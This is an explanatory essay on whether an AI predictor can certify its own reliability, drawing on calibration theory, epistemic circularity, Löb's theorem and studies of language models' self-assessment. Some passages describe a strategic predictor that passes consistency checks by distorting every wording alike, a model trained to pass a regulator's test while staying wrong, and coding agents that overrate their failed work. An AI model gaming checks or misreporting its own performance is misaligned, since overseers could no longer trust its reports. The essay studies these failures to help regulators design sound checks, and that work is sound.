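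An obvious repair is to add a hypothesis called "none of the above". In the coin example, this works very well if the added hypothesis happens to be that the coin is fair. If that hypothesis has a prior probability of one in a million and heads and tails come up equally often, it becomes as probable as the other two after about 62 tosses, and after 100 the odds in its favor are roughly 4,900 to 1.

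Bayes' rule can weigh a hypothesis only if the hypothesis gives the data some probability, and "something I haven't thought of" doesn't. Somebody has to choose the numbers, which turns it into another specific theory rather than a real "none of the above". If a predictor's theory gives each of 50 drugs with an unfamiliar mechanism a 3% chance of being toxic, and six prove toxic, the observed rate is four times what the theory predicts. Yet the theory still gives these results about 215,000 times the probability that a crude catch-all does if it gives every drug a 50% chance of being toxic, so the comparison makes a badly wrong theory look good.

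A better catch-all treats the rate of toxicity as unknown, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. It makes the same record 6.5 times as likely as the 3% theory does. If the catch-all starts with a probability of 1%, the record raises that to about 6%, and the predictor's probability that the next such drug is toxic rises from 3% to 3.6%. That is an improvement, but a regulator looking at six toxic drugs out of 50 would probably still think it too low.

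The flexible catch-all also misses some patterns. Dawid considers a forecaster who assumes that a coin has an unknown, fixed bias. If the coin alternates between heads and tails forever, the forecasts approach 50% and half the tosses are heads, so the calibration looks excellent. But if a tester selects only the tosses that follow a head, all of them are tails. Developers could add a theory of alternating coins, but another pattern would defeat the new mixture. Belot shows that, in his periodic-string problem, adjusting a prior in this way never eliminates failure. Even where a slight change lets a prior handle every string that used to defeat it, the new prior fails on infinitely many strings that the old one handled.

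Catch-alls can still be useful, because the errors that matter for drugs probably follow some patterns more often than others, and a theory can cover the likely ones. But even with a catch-all, "I am reliable" is a statement only about the theories on the list.

### A layer that learns from past errors

Developers could instead correct the predictor's output without changing the predictor. If a coin landed heads after only half of the forecasts that gave heads an 80% chance, a correction layer would change 80% to 50%. For drugs with an unfamiliar mechanism, it would change 3% to 12%.

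The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rule behind such corrections, which the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush defends. A calibration curve gives the objective probability y that a claim is true when a particular reasoner holds it with confidence x. If you know your own curve and hold a claim with confidence x, you should change your confidence to y. The rule still uses your original judgement, because x determines which point of the curve applies, and it can raise confidence as well as lower it.

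Dawid argues that a coherent forecaster with feedback cannot correct forecasts this way. The forecaster already knew the whole record when it gave the figure of 80%, so if it moved to 50% without new evidence, it would be assigning two probabilities to one event on the same evidence. If its prior had included theories about its own errors, the 80% would already have reflected them. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, likewise report a mathematical result that casts doubt on recalibrating probabilities from such curves.

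A separate layer of code need not be consistent with the predictor, but the combined system may not do any better. Dawid warns that a forecaster with a good overall calibration curve may still fail on a subset of cases, as with the alternating coin. *Calibeating* shows that a procedure using some randomness can improve on an existing forecaster while being calibrated itself. Randomness helps because an adversary like Oakes's needs to know the forecast before choosing the outcome. This guarantee is limited, since randomised procedures can pass calibration tests without any knowledge of the subject. A regulator could not infer from the layer's good calibration that the system's forecasts reflect knowledge of livers.

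In Scientist AI, the layer would also have to learn only from questions whose answers a published figure cannot affect, such as those about toxicity. Otherwise it would bring back the pressure towards self-fulfilling forecasts that Bengio and colleagues want to keep out of training.

### Checks from outside the model

Anyone not committed to the coin predictor's two theories can easily spot its failure. Out of 100 forecasts near 80%, only about 50 came true. If the model were right, the probability of so large a gap would be below one in 30 million. An outsider can reject the model on that basis without having a better one, but "none of the above" could not work without a rival that assigned probabilities to the data.

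Dawid eventually recommended checks of this kind. He thought a forecaster should treat a personal distribution as tentatively as the output of someone else's forecasting system, and change it if an event that was chosen in advance and had a probability close to zero occurs. He cites the statistician George Box for a similar view of science, as a series of Bayesian models that researchers test and replace. A person who revises a distribution this way is being incoherent, but Dawid saw no difficulty in the case of a machine. People use a medical diagnosis system only as long as it seems to work and never thought it infallible, and the regulator is in the same position with the predictor.

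If each of the 50 unfamiliar drugs had a 3% chance of being toxic, six or more would turn out to be toxic about 0.4% of the time. Seeing that many is good reason to distrust the ratings, provided the regulator picked this group in advance. Someone who searched 100 unrelated groups of 50 would have about a 31% chance of finding at least one result this extreme even if every rating were right.

Dawid admitted that he knew of no clear principles for applying such tests in detail, and that nothing guarantees the replacement will be better calibrated. Kadane pressed the first point, writing that no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a claim about the infinite long run, and that a forecaster whose distribution already specifies how to respond to every possible record has no reason to do anything else. This is a reasonable defence of a perfectly coherent person who has thought of everything,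 but a weak one of a predictor whose Explainer never proposed the genetic trait. The predictor could calculate the 0.4% if asked, but Bayes' rule contains no step at which it would discard all its theories because of that figure, so somebody else has to decide whether to discard them.

### Why the predictor cannot expect to be mostly wrong

Dawid's theorem concerns the long run, but a simpler limit applies to what a reasoner believes at a given moment. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish news that a faculty is unreliable, meaning that it tracks the truth poorly, from news that it is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to give wrong answers. They argue that the two call for very different responses, and they prove limits on how mistaken one can reasonably consider oneself.

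If the predictor gives "C is safe" a probability above 99%, and knows that it does, it cannot also give a 5% probability to being confidently wrong about C, because being wrong would mean that C is not safe, which has a probability below 1%. More generally, a coherent reasoner that picks the answer it considers more likely gives itself at most a 50% chance of being wrong on any yes-or-no question, so it cannot expect to be wrong about most of them. It can still give a substantial probability to being wrong about all of them at once. For example, if it holds 100 claims at 60% each and they all depend on one fact, it may assign a 40% probability to every one of them being false.

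This limit does not apply to other people's beliefs. Egan and Elga describe a geologist who studies a colleague's track record and concludes that the colleague is usually wrong about geology. She then discovers that she is the colleague. They advise her to change her opinions about geology until the description no longer fits her. The right change depends on what the record shows. If the predictor's ratings turn out to be unrelated to toxicity, it should ignore them and return to the general rate of toxicity among new medicines. If the drugs it rated as safest turn out to be toxic more often than the rest, it should reverse the ratings, because they still contain information.

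The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this gives the geologist no reason to change her beliefs. If she believes only that she used to be an anti-expert, she has no grounds for revising what she believes now. If she believes that she still is one, she is incoherent. The objection is less of a problem for a predictor that treats its old ratings as the record of system X. It can conclude that X was wrong about most unfamiliar drugs and answer the question about C accordingly, without holding a current belief that it considers mistaken. But it still needs a theory that allows for X's ratings to have been that bad.

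In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, Bommarito (2010) argues that real people, unlike ideal reasoners, are sometimes more rational for believing that they are anti-experts. Q is not an ideal reasoner either, so it might well break the limit. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 drugs a 3% chance of being toxic and then, in the same context, expects 120 of them to be toxic. No coherent distribution gives both answers, so the regulator would know without testing any drugs that at least one of those figures differs from the ideal posterior.

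## When using a source to vouch for itself is worthless

In the last example, the predictor's own answers revealed a fault because they contradicted each other. If they had agreed, the regulator would have learned much less, since a predictor with false theories can also be consistent. Some ways of checking a source against itself give a reassuring result whatever the source is like. For example, an honest man and a liar will both say yes if asked whether they are honest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts that the 18th-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought using reason to prove reason reliable was as ridiculous as asking a man this question.

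### Checking a gauge against itself

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considered how someone might show that the senses are reliable. They could collect a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking and listening, find that 97% were true, and conclude that the senses are usually right. This argument isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, because its conclusion isn't one of its premises. But checking a belief in the sample, such as that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, means looking out of the window, examining a photograph or reading an instrument, all of which use the senses. Alston called this reliance on the source being tested epistemic circularity.

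Alston didn't think the circularity made the argument useless. If people can be justified in believing what they see without first showing that eyesight is reliable, then they can collect the sample and conclude that it is. But the argument can't rationally convince anyone who really doubts the senses, because that person would reject the premises too. In a later book that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Alston admitted that a crystal-ball gazer could make the same argument. If crystal balls are reliable, the gazer can show it by using a crystal ball to check their record.

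Alston calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability takes some premises from the source itself. Perception, memory and reasoning are plausibly basic, so people have to accept some circularity when they argue that these sources are reliable. Scientist AI's predictor is not basic for questions about drug safety, because hospitals eventually learn which drugs damage the liver. It would come closer to being basic if people relied on it for questions they had no other way of answering. They could then check it only on similar questions with known answers.

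Jonathan Vogel's example is a petrol gauge, a source that people could easily check in another way. Roxanne trusts the gauge in her car without knowing whether it is reliable, although it is. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full, notes that the reading matches the tank, and counts this as a success. She does the same when it reads "¼". After ten days the gauge has a perfect record, so she concludes that it is reliable, though she has never checked the tank with a dipstick.

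A regulator could make the same mistake with the predictor. Suppose the predictor gives each of 100 medicines a 3% chance of being toxic, and the regulator lists all of them as safe. The regulator then asks the predictor how many of these verdicts are correct. With no new evidence, a coherent predictor's estimate will be 97, even if 12 of the medicines are toxic and only 88 verdicts are correct.

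### Easy knowledge

Vogel used Roxanne to attack reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Stewart Cohen argued that the problem extends to any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable, because such a theory also seems to let them learn too easily that it is reliable. *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* discusses his example of a father who sees a table and believes that it is red. The father infers that it is not white, and therefore that it is not a white table under red lights. He seems to have ruled out misleading lighting without checking the lights.

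The obvious remedy, requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they trust it, threatens to make knowledge impossible. *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (Cohen, 2010) explains this problem for perception. People would need to know that their senses are reliable before trusting them, but they can't find that out without using their senses.

A Bayesian predictor that calculates correctly avoids the father's mistake. In the simplified case with two theories about compound C and a trial of 1,000 patients, the predictor gave C a 17% chance of being toxic before the trial. A toxic drug had a 13.5% chance of producing no cases of liver failure, so the probability that C was toxic and the trial would miss it was 2.3%. After the trial found no cases, this probability rose to 2.9%. The result made C look safer, but it also slightly raised the probability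 that the trial had missed a toxic drug. So the regulator can't use the reassuring result as evidence that the trial wasn't misleading.

### A check that could not have failed

In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum explains what is wrong with Roxanne's procedure with the old idea that an investigation which can't undermine a conclusion can't support it either. He calls hers a no-lose investigation, which he defines by three conditions. At the start, she has no justification for believing the gauge is reliable. She knows that nothing she is about to do will justify believing it is unreliable. And she knows that if it is reliable, she will end up justified in believing so. Titelbaum argues that, apart from a few special cases such as memory loss, no correct theory of justification allows all three at once.

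In his own example, a king has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a great seducer. The king orders him to entertain the court with stories of his conquests, which must be true if the rumour is true and convincingly invented if it is false. Every story the jester tells happens to be true. The king would still be absurd to conclude that the rumour is right, because he arranged to hear convincing stories either way. A developer who trained a model to describe itself as safe, whether or not it was, would learn as little from its answer.

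As the likelihood ratio showed, a test that every system passes leaves the regulator's confidence unchanged. A check that the predictor is merely very likely to pass can't raise it much either:

P(reliable | pass) ≤ P(reliable) / P(pass)

The probability that the predictor is reliable and passes can't exceed the probability that it is reliable, so a regulator who is 90% confident that the predictor is reliable and 99% sure that it will pass can be at most 90.9% confident after it passes.

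To make sure that Roxanne's check can't fail, Titelbaum has to add that her brother drives the car and partly refills it every day, so that no pattern of readings would look suspicious. Without him, Roxanne could discover a fault from the readings alone. She would know that something was wrong if the gauge rose from a quarter to a half on a motorway with no stop for petrol.

Vogel had doubted this diagnosis because the process by which I come to believe that I'm conscious could never lead me to believe that I'm not, yet it is surely reliable. Titelbaum replies that this case doesn't meet his first condition, because there is never a time when I can investigate the question but lack justification for the answer. This seems right, and the predictor has a similar case. If somebody asks whether it is running, the only correct answer is "yes", but any answer would prove that it is running. The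 regulator's question about reliability is different, because an unreliable predictor can also answer it.

Other philosophers explain the problem differently. Weisberg (2010), in *Bootstrapping in General*, treats Roxanne's reasoning as bad induction, like generalising from a small or biased sample. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, reply that rejecting all such reasoning goes too far and that modest restrictions are enough. Michael Cohen (2025), in *Perfect-Recall and Bootstrapping Reasoning*, finds a fallacy in how the reasoning uses the assumption that people remember everything they knew.

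Weisberg's explanation fits the 100 medicines, because the predictor's verdicts and the marks for them came from the same source. But it can't explain every case. In a variant from Titelbaum, Roxanne knows that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. If she is allowed to believe its first reading, she can deduce without any induction that it is always right, and that deduction is just as suspicious. The no-lose diagnosis covers this case too, because she still had no chance of finding out that the gauge was wrong.

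### Asking the source directly

Roxanne builds up a record for her gauge, but the regulator may simply ask the predictor whether it is reliable. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) compares the two procedures. In its example, Raymond visits an island of knights, knaves and fools. Knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks an islander, "Are you a knight?"

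Suppose the three types are equally common. Every knight truthfully says yes, every knave falsely says yes, and half the fools say yes. If Raymond hears "yes", the probability that he has met a knight rises from 33% to 40%, but so does the probability that he has met a knave. He would do better to ask whether two and two make four, because a "yes" would rule out knaves and raise the probability of a knight to 67%.

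Barnett argues, with some qualifications, that nothing is especially wrong with trusting a source about its own reliability, and that the mistake is to trust a questionable source about anything. On this view, a regulator who doubts the 3% figure for compound C has the same reason to doubt the predictor's assurance that the figure is reliable, and no extra reason. Barnett may be right about when to trust an answer, but some answers are much more useful than others for finding out what kind of source gave them. Raymond's question was a poor choice because the worst source gives the same answer as the best.

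### Whether circular support can be harmless

Some philosophers think that people can learn by circular reasoning that their senses are reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two such defences.

Michael Bergmann's defence of circular support depends on whether the person already doubts the source. If I doubt my colour vision, I lose my justification for every belief based on it, and I can't recover that justification with an argument built from those same beliefs. Considering the question and suspending judgement also counts as doubt. Someone who has never had such a doubt hasn't lost that justification, so circular support may do no harm.

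Ernest Sosa distinguishes animal knowledge, a true belief produced by a reliable process, from reflective knowledge, which also requires a coherent view of one's sources and their reliability. A woman with good eyesight has animal knowledge of what she sees. She also learns by using her eyes that they work, and her beliefs about the world and about her eyesight now support each other. Sosa thinks this gives her reflective knowledge. Stewart Cohen and James Van Cleve object that she has acquired it as easily as before, by the same reasoning.

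Neither defence helps a regulator who already doubts the predictor. A regulator who asks whether the 3% figure is trustworthy has at least suspended judgement, and Bergmann thinks circular reasoning can't remove that kind of doubt. On Sosa's account, the regulator would gain knowledge only if the predictor is reliable, which is what the regulator wants to find out. Guido Melchior similarly argues that bootstrapping can't persuade someone who doubts that a source is reliable, although it may eventually persuade someone who was at first unaware that it is. An agency that had used the predictor for years without wondering about its reliability might be in that position, but so was Roxanne, and most people feel that she learned nothing.

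The defences do help with the objection that outside checks are also circular, and so no better than the predictor's evidence about itself. A toxicologist who checks the predictor's ratings relies on her eyes, her memory and her laboratory's instruments, and she can't prove all of these reliable without using some of them. Even if all evidence is circular in this way, her check is better because the people involved doubt the predictor but not her eyesight. If somebody did doubt her eyesight, an optician could test it. Her eyesight is also unlikely to fail on exactly the drugs that the predictor gets wrong.

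### Why a proof system cannot endorse all its own proofs

Mathematical logic limits how far a formal system can vouch for itself. One such system is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can number the system's statements and proofs, which lets the system express facts about its own proofs as facts about numbers. For example, a system T of this kind can express Con(T), the statement that no proof in T ends in 0 = 1.

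In 1931, Kurt Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system T cannot prove Con(T). The theorem requires that a computer program could list T's axioms and that T contains enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs. If Prov(A) stands for "T proves A", the second requirement comes to three conditions:

- If T proves A, then T proves Prov(A).
- T proves that if Prov(A → B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B).
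- T proves that if Prov(A), then Prov(Prov(A)).

In 1955, Martin Löb proved a more general result under the same conditions. If T proves "Prov(A) → A", meaning that A is true if T proves it, then T already proves A.

Löb's proof uses a statement S that refers to its own provability. Gödel's numbering makes it possible to construct S so that T proves it equivalent to "Prov(S) → A". The argument then runs as follows:

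1. If T proves S, it also proves Prov(S), by the first condition, and "Prov(S) → A", because that is equivalent to S. It therefore proves A. The other two conditions let T carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves "Prov(S) → Prov(A)".
2. We have assumed that T proves "Prov(A) → A". Together with step 1, this means that T proves "Prov(S) → A".
3. That statement is equivalent to S, so T proves S. By the first condition, T also proves Prov(S), and from step 2 it follows that T proves A.

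Now suppose that T proved all its own proofs reliable, by proving "Prov(A) → A" for every statement A. By Löb's theorem, T would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent system can therefore prove "Prov(A) → A" only when it can already prove A, and then proving "Prov(A) → A" adds nothing. Gödel's theorem is the special case in which A is 0 = 1, because "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1".

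An inconsistent system of this kind proves every statement, including its own consistency. Reid's honest man and liar give the same answer, but only an inconsistent T proves Con(T), so a proof of Con(T) in T shows that T is inconsistent.

#### What this does not show about a predictor

Gödel's theorem limits only what a system can prove about itself, and doesn't show that the systems it covers are unreliable. Nearly all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and set theory, a stronger system, proves that it is.

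The predictor also isn't a proof system. If Q assigns 95% probability to the statement that its answer lies within one percentage point of the ideal posterior, it hasn't proved the statement, so Löb's argument, which requires a proof, doesn't apply. The statement may still be correct, and Q may have good grounds for it. Gödel's work therefore doesn't justify dismissing all self-assessment. The theorems would apply directly to a safety check that works by formal proof. A consistent proof checker couldn't prove that everything an identical copy proves is true, so it couldn't certify the copy as reliable in all cases.

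### Two partial ways round the limit

HOL Light is a program that checks mathematical proofs. Every proof it accepts passes through a core of about 400 lines of code, so a mistake there could let through a false theorem. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison used the program to verify a detailed model of its own core. He first used the full system to prove that it is consistent without the axiom of infinity, which asserts that an infinite collection exists. He then proved the full system consistent by adding an axiom that supplies a larger collection of objects than HOL Light's own axioms do.

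Both results are compatible with Gödel's theorem because in each case the system doing the proving is stronger than the one it proves consistent. The proofs offer little to someone who doubts HOL Light's axioms, since they rely on those same axioms or on even more. They are better evidence that the core has no faulty rule, because if a rule in the model had allowed a false conclusion, Harrison would have got stuck trying to show that it leads only from truths to truths.

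Like Harrison's proof with the extra axiom, the safety argument for Scientist AI rests on assumptions it does not prove. The regulator would have no more reason to accept those assumptions if the predictor repeated the argument.

The other way around the limit is to give up certainty. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Each probability is the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and a theorem prover gradually settles the bets. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

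They prove that such a system comes to trust its own later probabilities. Roughly, if it supposes that its probability for A will be above p at some later date, then its probability for A today, given that supposition, is at least about p:

P_today(A | P_later(A) > p) ≳ p

Suppose the system kept violating this by selling tickets for 60 cents when it would later charge more than 80. Traders could buy early and sell later for unlimited profit. The system also becomes almost certain that no proof up to a given length derives a contradiction from its axioms, even though by Gödel's theorem those axioms can't prove that no such proof exists at any length.

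These results hold only in the long run, and the theorem doesn't give a limit on how long that takes. The self-trust is also approximate, with a slightly blurred threshold in place of the sharp threshold p, because a system with exact knowledge of its own probabilities would run into paradoxes, such as a statement that is true only if the system thinks it unlikely.

For the regulator, the most relevant feature of logical induction is probably the theorem prover, an outside source of correct answers that eventually settles the bets. Without it, traders couldn't profit from the system's mistakes. The system learns to trust a later version of itself that has more proofs and has done more computation. A comparable result for Q would be about the gap between Q and P_n, and wouldn't show whether the trials of compound C enrolled the right patients. Every system that meets the trading condition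 eventually acquires this trust, however bad its early probabilities are, so as with the certainty in Dawid's theorem, a regulator can't use it to tell a good system from a bad one at the time of asking.

### Which self-checks can fail

The regulator can still learn something by asking the predictor questions whose answers could reveal a fault. The simplest method is to ask the same thing in different ways. Suppose Q gives a probability of 3% to "compound C causes liver failure in more than one patient in 1,000" and 92% to "compound C causes liver failure in at most one patient in 1,000". Exactly one statement is true, so the ideal posteriors add up to 100%. Q's answers add up to 95%, so at least one of them must differ from the ideal posterior by at least 2.5 percentage points. This gives the regulator a minimum size for the computational error without knowing P_n.

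This check could even expose the missed genetic trait, but only if one wording leads the Explainer to propose it and another does not. Q would then give 11% for the first wording and 3% for the second.

Contradictions reveal only errors that vary from one answer to the next. Alvin Goldman suggests that the relevant alternative to reliable eyesight is eyesight that misleads us at random, which we would notice because our beliefs would contradict each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article replies that it may instead be eyesight that misleads us systematically, in which case we would go on believing it reliable. In a predictor, a systematic error may come from the ideal posterior itself. The coin predictor that considered only 20% and 80% calculated perfectly, so it would have passed every consistency check. A strategic predictor could also pass if it distorted its answers to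 every wording of a question by the same amount.

Whether a self-check can fail therefore depends on which fault the regulator is looking for:

| Self-check | Can it reveal an error in Q's computation? | Can it reveal an error in P_n? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an identical query | No | No |
| Asking the predictor to mark its own verdicts | Rarely | No |
| Comparing paraphrases and opposites | Yes, unless every wording produces the same error | No |
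| Asking for an interval around P_n | Yes, unless the Explainer leaves out the same theory again | No |
| Comparing forecasts with outcomes | Yes | Yes, on similar questions |

Only the comparison with outcomes can reveal an error in P_n, because only it uses information from outside the predictor. Suppose 20 patients are due for liver tests next week. The regulator could ask the predictor to give, for each patient, a range that has a 90% chance of containing the reading. About 18 readings should fall inside their ranges. If only 11 do, something is wrong, since a result that bad would happen about once in 17,000 times if the ranges were right and the patients' readings were independent.

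Titelbaum suggests that a check is independent partly because the person carrying it out would notice a bad result. This also applies to checking Q by paraphrasing a question. If the developer's software averages Q's answers to ten wordings and shows the regulator only the average, the answers may disagree badly without the regulator finding out.

Paraphrase checks also lose their value if developers train the predictor to pass them. Suppose a regulator is 90% confident that a predictor is sound, and that sound predictors pass a test of ten paraphrases 95% of the time while faulty ones pass 60% of the time. A pass raises the regulator's confidence to 93%, and a failure lowers it to 53%. Now suppose developers use contradictions between answers to paraphrases as a training signal, so that 99% of sound predictors and 98% of faulty ones pass. Training may have removed some errors, but it may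 also have taught the predictor to give the same wrong answer to every wording. A pass then raises the regulator's confidence only from 90% to 90.1%. To keep the test useful, the regulator would have to write its own paraphrases and not show them to the developers.

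## What experiments show about models judging their own answers

LawZero's Scientist AI predictor has no public track record yet, so the nearest evidence on self-assessment comes from language models. These models first learn to predict the next word in text, including the words people use to express confidence or doubt. Developers then usually reward them for answers that people like or that pass tests. The Scientist AI predictor would have no such reward training, and its data would separate facts from claims. It would also output probabilities directly, while a chatbot expresses confidence by generating text such as "I'm 90% sure." The most comparable systems are base models, which have had only the next-word training, but most recent studies of confidence use finished commercial models.

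### Whether confidence matches accuracy

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an Anthropic study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). It tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. The largest model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. It did much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which it picked too rarely. A predictor that weighs theories faces a similar difficulty, because ranking the candidates on a list is easier than noticing that the right one is missing.

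The researchers then showed each model its own answer to a question and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability the model gives to "true" is called P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50% for typical answers. With 20 worked examples, it became reasonably well calibrated, and the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right much more often than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before asking about one of them also helped, though less so for long answers such as computer programs.

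P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it answers. The researchers trained an extra output to give this estimate. They had the model try each trivia question 30 times, and if it was right 20 times, the training pushed P(IK) for that question towards two thirds. P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions. To test it on other tasks, they measured its AUROC, which is the chance that P(IK) is higher for a random question the model can answer than for a random one it can't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

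| Task | P(IK) trained on trivia only | P(IK) trained on every task except the maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

On tasks it had never seen, P(IK) still separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't better than chance, but it was often poorly calibrated. After training on trivia alone, it was mostly too low. Training on more tasks improved its calibration on the unseen maths problems but made it too high instead. Bengio hopes that a predictor will err on the safe side, by answering "unknown" unnecessarily. These results give a regulator no reason to count on that for a drug with an unfamiliar mechanism, since the direction of the error depended on which other tasks were included in training.

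Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at models trained with rewards based on human feedback. These models seemed badly calibrated, because this training concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. A single adjustment that spread the probabilities out again largely fixed this on three tests. The finding supports LawZero's decision to leave out reward training, although the models are four years old.

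#### Recent models

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results. On average, the models gave their preferred answer a probability of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on difficult tests, such as logic puzzles from the American law school entrance exam, and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists also find in people and call the hard-easy effect.

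The LifeEval test comes unusually close to comparing Q with a known correct probability. A model is given a person's sex and an age the person reached, predicts the age at death, and gives the probability that its prediction is right within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the actual probability, so researchers don't have to infer it from a handful of outcomes. For predictions within one year, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, and the actual probability was 9.6%.

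On LifeEval, the five models sold as reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, judged their own answers far better than the six ordinary chat models. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average chance of being right was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the chat models. This is encouraging for a design that can use more computation on hard questions. But life expectancy has published tables, so the result is weak evidence about questions without them.

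Newer models still differ widely in how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares the two for several companies' models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

 

On the plain version of the test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Fable 5 gave 97 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more. Its average confidence in those answers was 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. Of the 20 answers with a confidence in the 80s, only 13 were right. GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90%, with an average of 98.5%. That average implies about two mistakes, but it made 21. When the researchers buried the relevant evidence, Fable 5 was also overconfident in its most confident answers, with an average confidence of 93.5% and 88.9% right. A regulator therefore can't assume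 that one model's good record applies to another model, or that a good record on tidy evidence applies to messy evidence.

The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that smaller models tend to be overconfident regardless of the task, and larger models when the task is difficult. It also distinguishes between whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy and whether it matches the uncertainty inside the network. A model may do one without the other. Q's ordinary answers can hardly misstate its internal uncertainty, because the probability is the output. But a mismatch could arise when the regulator asks how close a 3% figure is to the ideal posterior, because that is a new question with its own answer.

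### Forecasting success at a task

Before relying on the predictor, the regulator would like to know whether it will do well. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to succeed at each of 1,140 short programming tasks. They switched off the models' reasoning so that the models couldn't solve a task before answering. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they wouldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except within the Claude family.

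In a second experiment, researchers offered a model nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. The model could accept or decline each contract, and it earned a dollar if it accepted and succeeded but lost a dollar if it accepted and failed. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could do half of them, which meant that accepting everything would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and made almost no profit, even though the conversation included its earlier failures. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It had mainly become more cautious and was hardly better at telling which tasks it could do.

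The models' decisions made sense given the chances they had estimated, but those estimates were too high. A careful decision rule, such as a guardrail, therefore won't make up for an inflated self-assessment if it relies on one.

Barkan and colleagues tested whether a model's estimates of its own success improve as it gets further into a task, as they expected. They used 500 software repairs and asked for a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start. These results show that more work on a problem doesn't always give a model a better idea of how the work is going. They don't refute the 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, which relies on longer reasoning to reduce the uncertainty of a first estimate, because the models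 tested were writing programs rather than weighing explanations.

Later coding agents misjudge their work in different directions. *AgentTime* (2026) compares agents' estimates of their own scores with the results of hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 percentage points on average, and often predicted about 80% even for work that had failed. On one project, two models recognised that their work had gone badly but still guessed around 70%, when their real scores were 7% and 14.5%. Claude Opus 5 mostly underrated itself. For example, it predicted 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. The researchers asked Opus 5 for its estimate in a separate turn of the conversation and asked the two older models in the same turn, which may explain part of the difference.

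Perhaps the most demanding test so far used unsolved problems, so the model couldn't have remembered the answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. It gave each one a probability, then tried the 87 that remained after an audit removed 13. The AUROC was 0.714, so a conjecture it resolved had about a 71% chance of having received a higher probability than one it didn't. That is a respectable result, because the model had already excluded the conjectures it considered itself unlikely to resolve and had to distinguish among the rest.

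So models are often better at ranking their chances of being right than at stating them as numbers. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models that estimated probabilities for individual cases. The estimates were typically poorly calibrated, but the more extreme ones were more often right, so people could use them to decide when a model should abstain. Asking a model to rate its skill at a whole task worked less well. This suggests that the regulator should use the predictor's uncertainty about each drug to decide which to test first, rather than ask it how good it is at toxicology.

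### Whether models have inside knowledge of themselves

An outsider can also guess that a model will fail on hard questions. A model's self-assessment adds to that guess only if the model has information about itself that others lack, which researchers call privileged access. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Looking Inward*. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own answers, such as the second character it would write if asked to continue a list of animals. They then trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number of facts about Llama's answers, and asked both models new kinds of questions about Llama.

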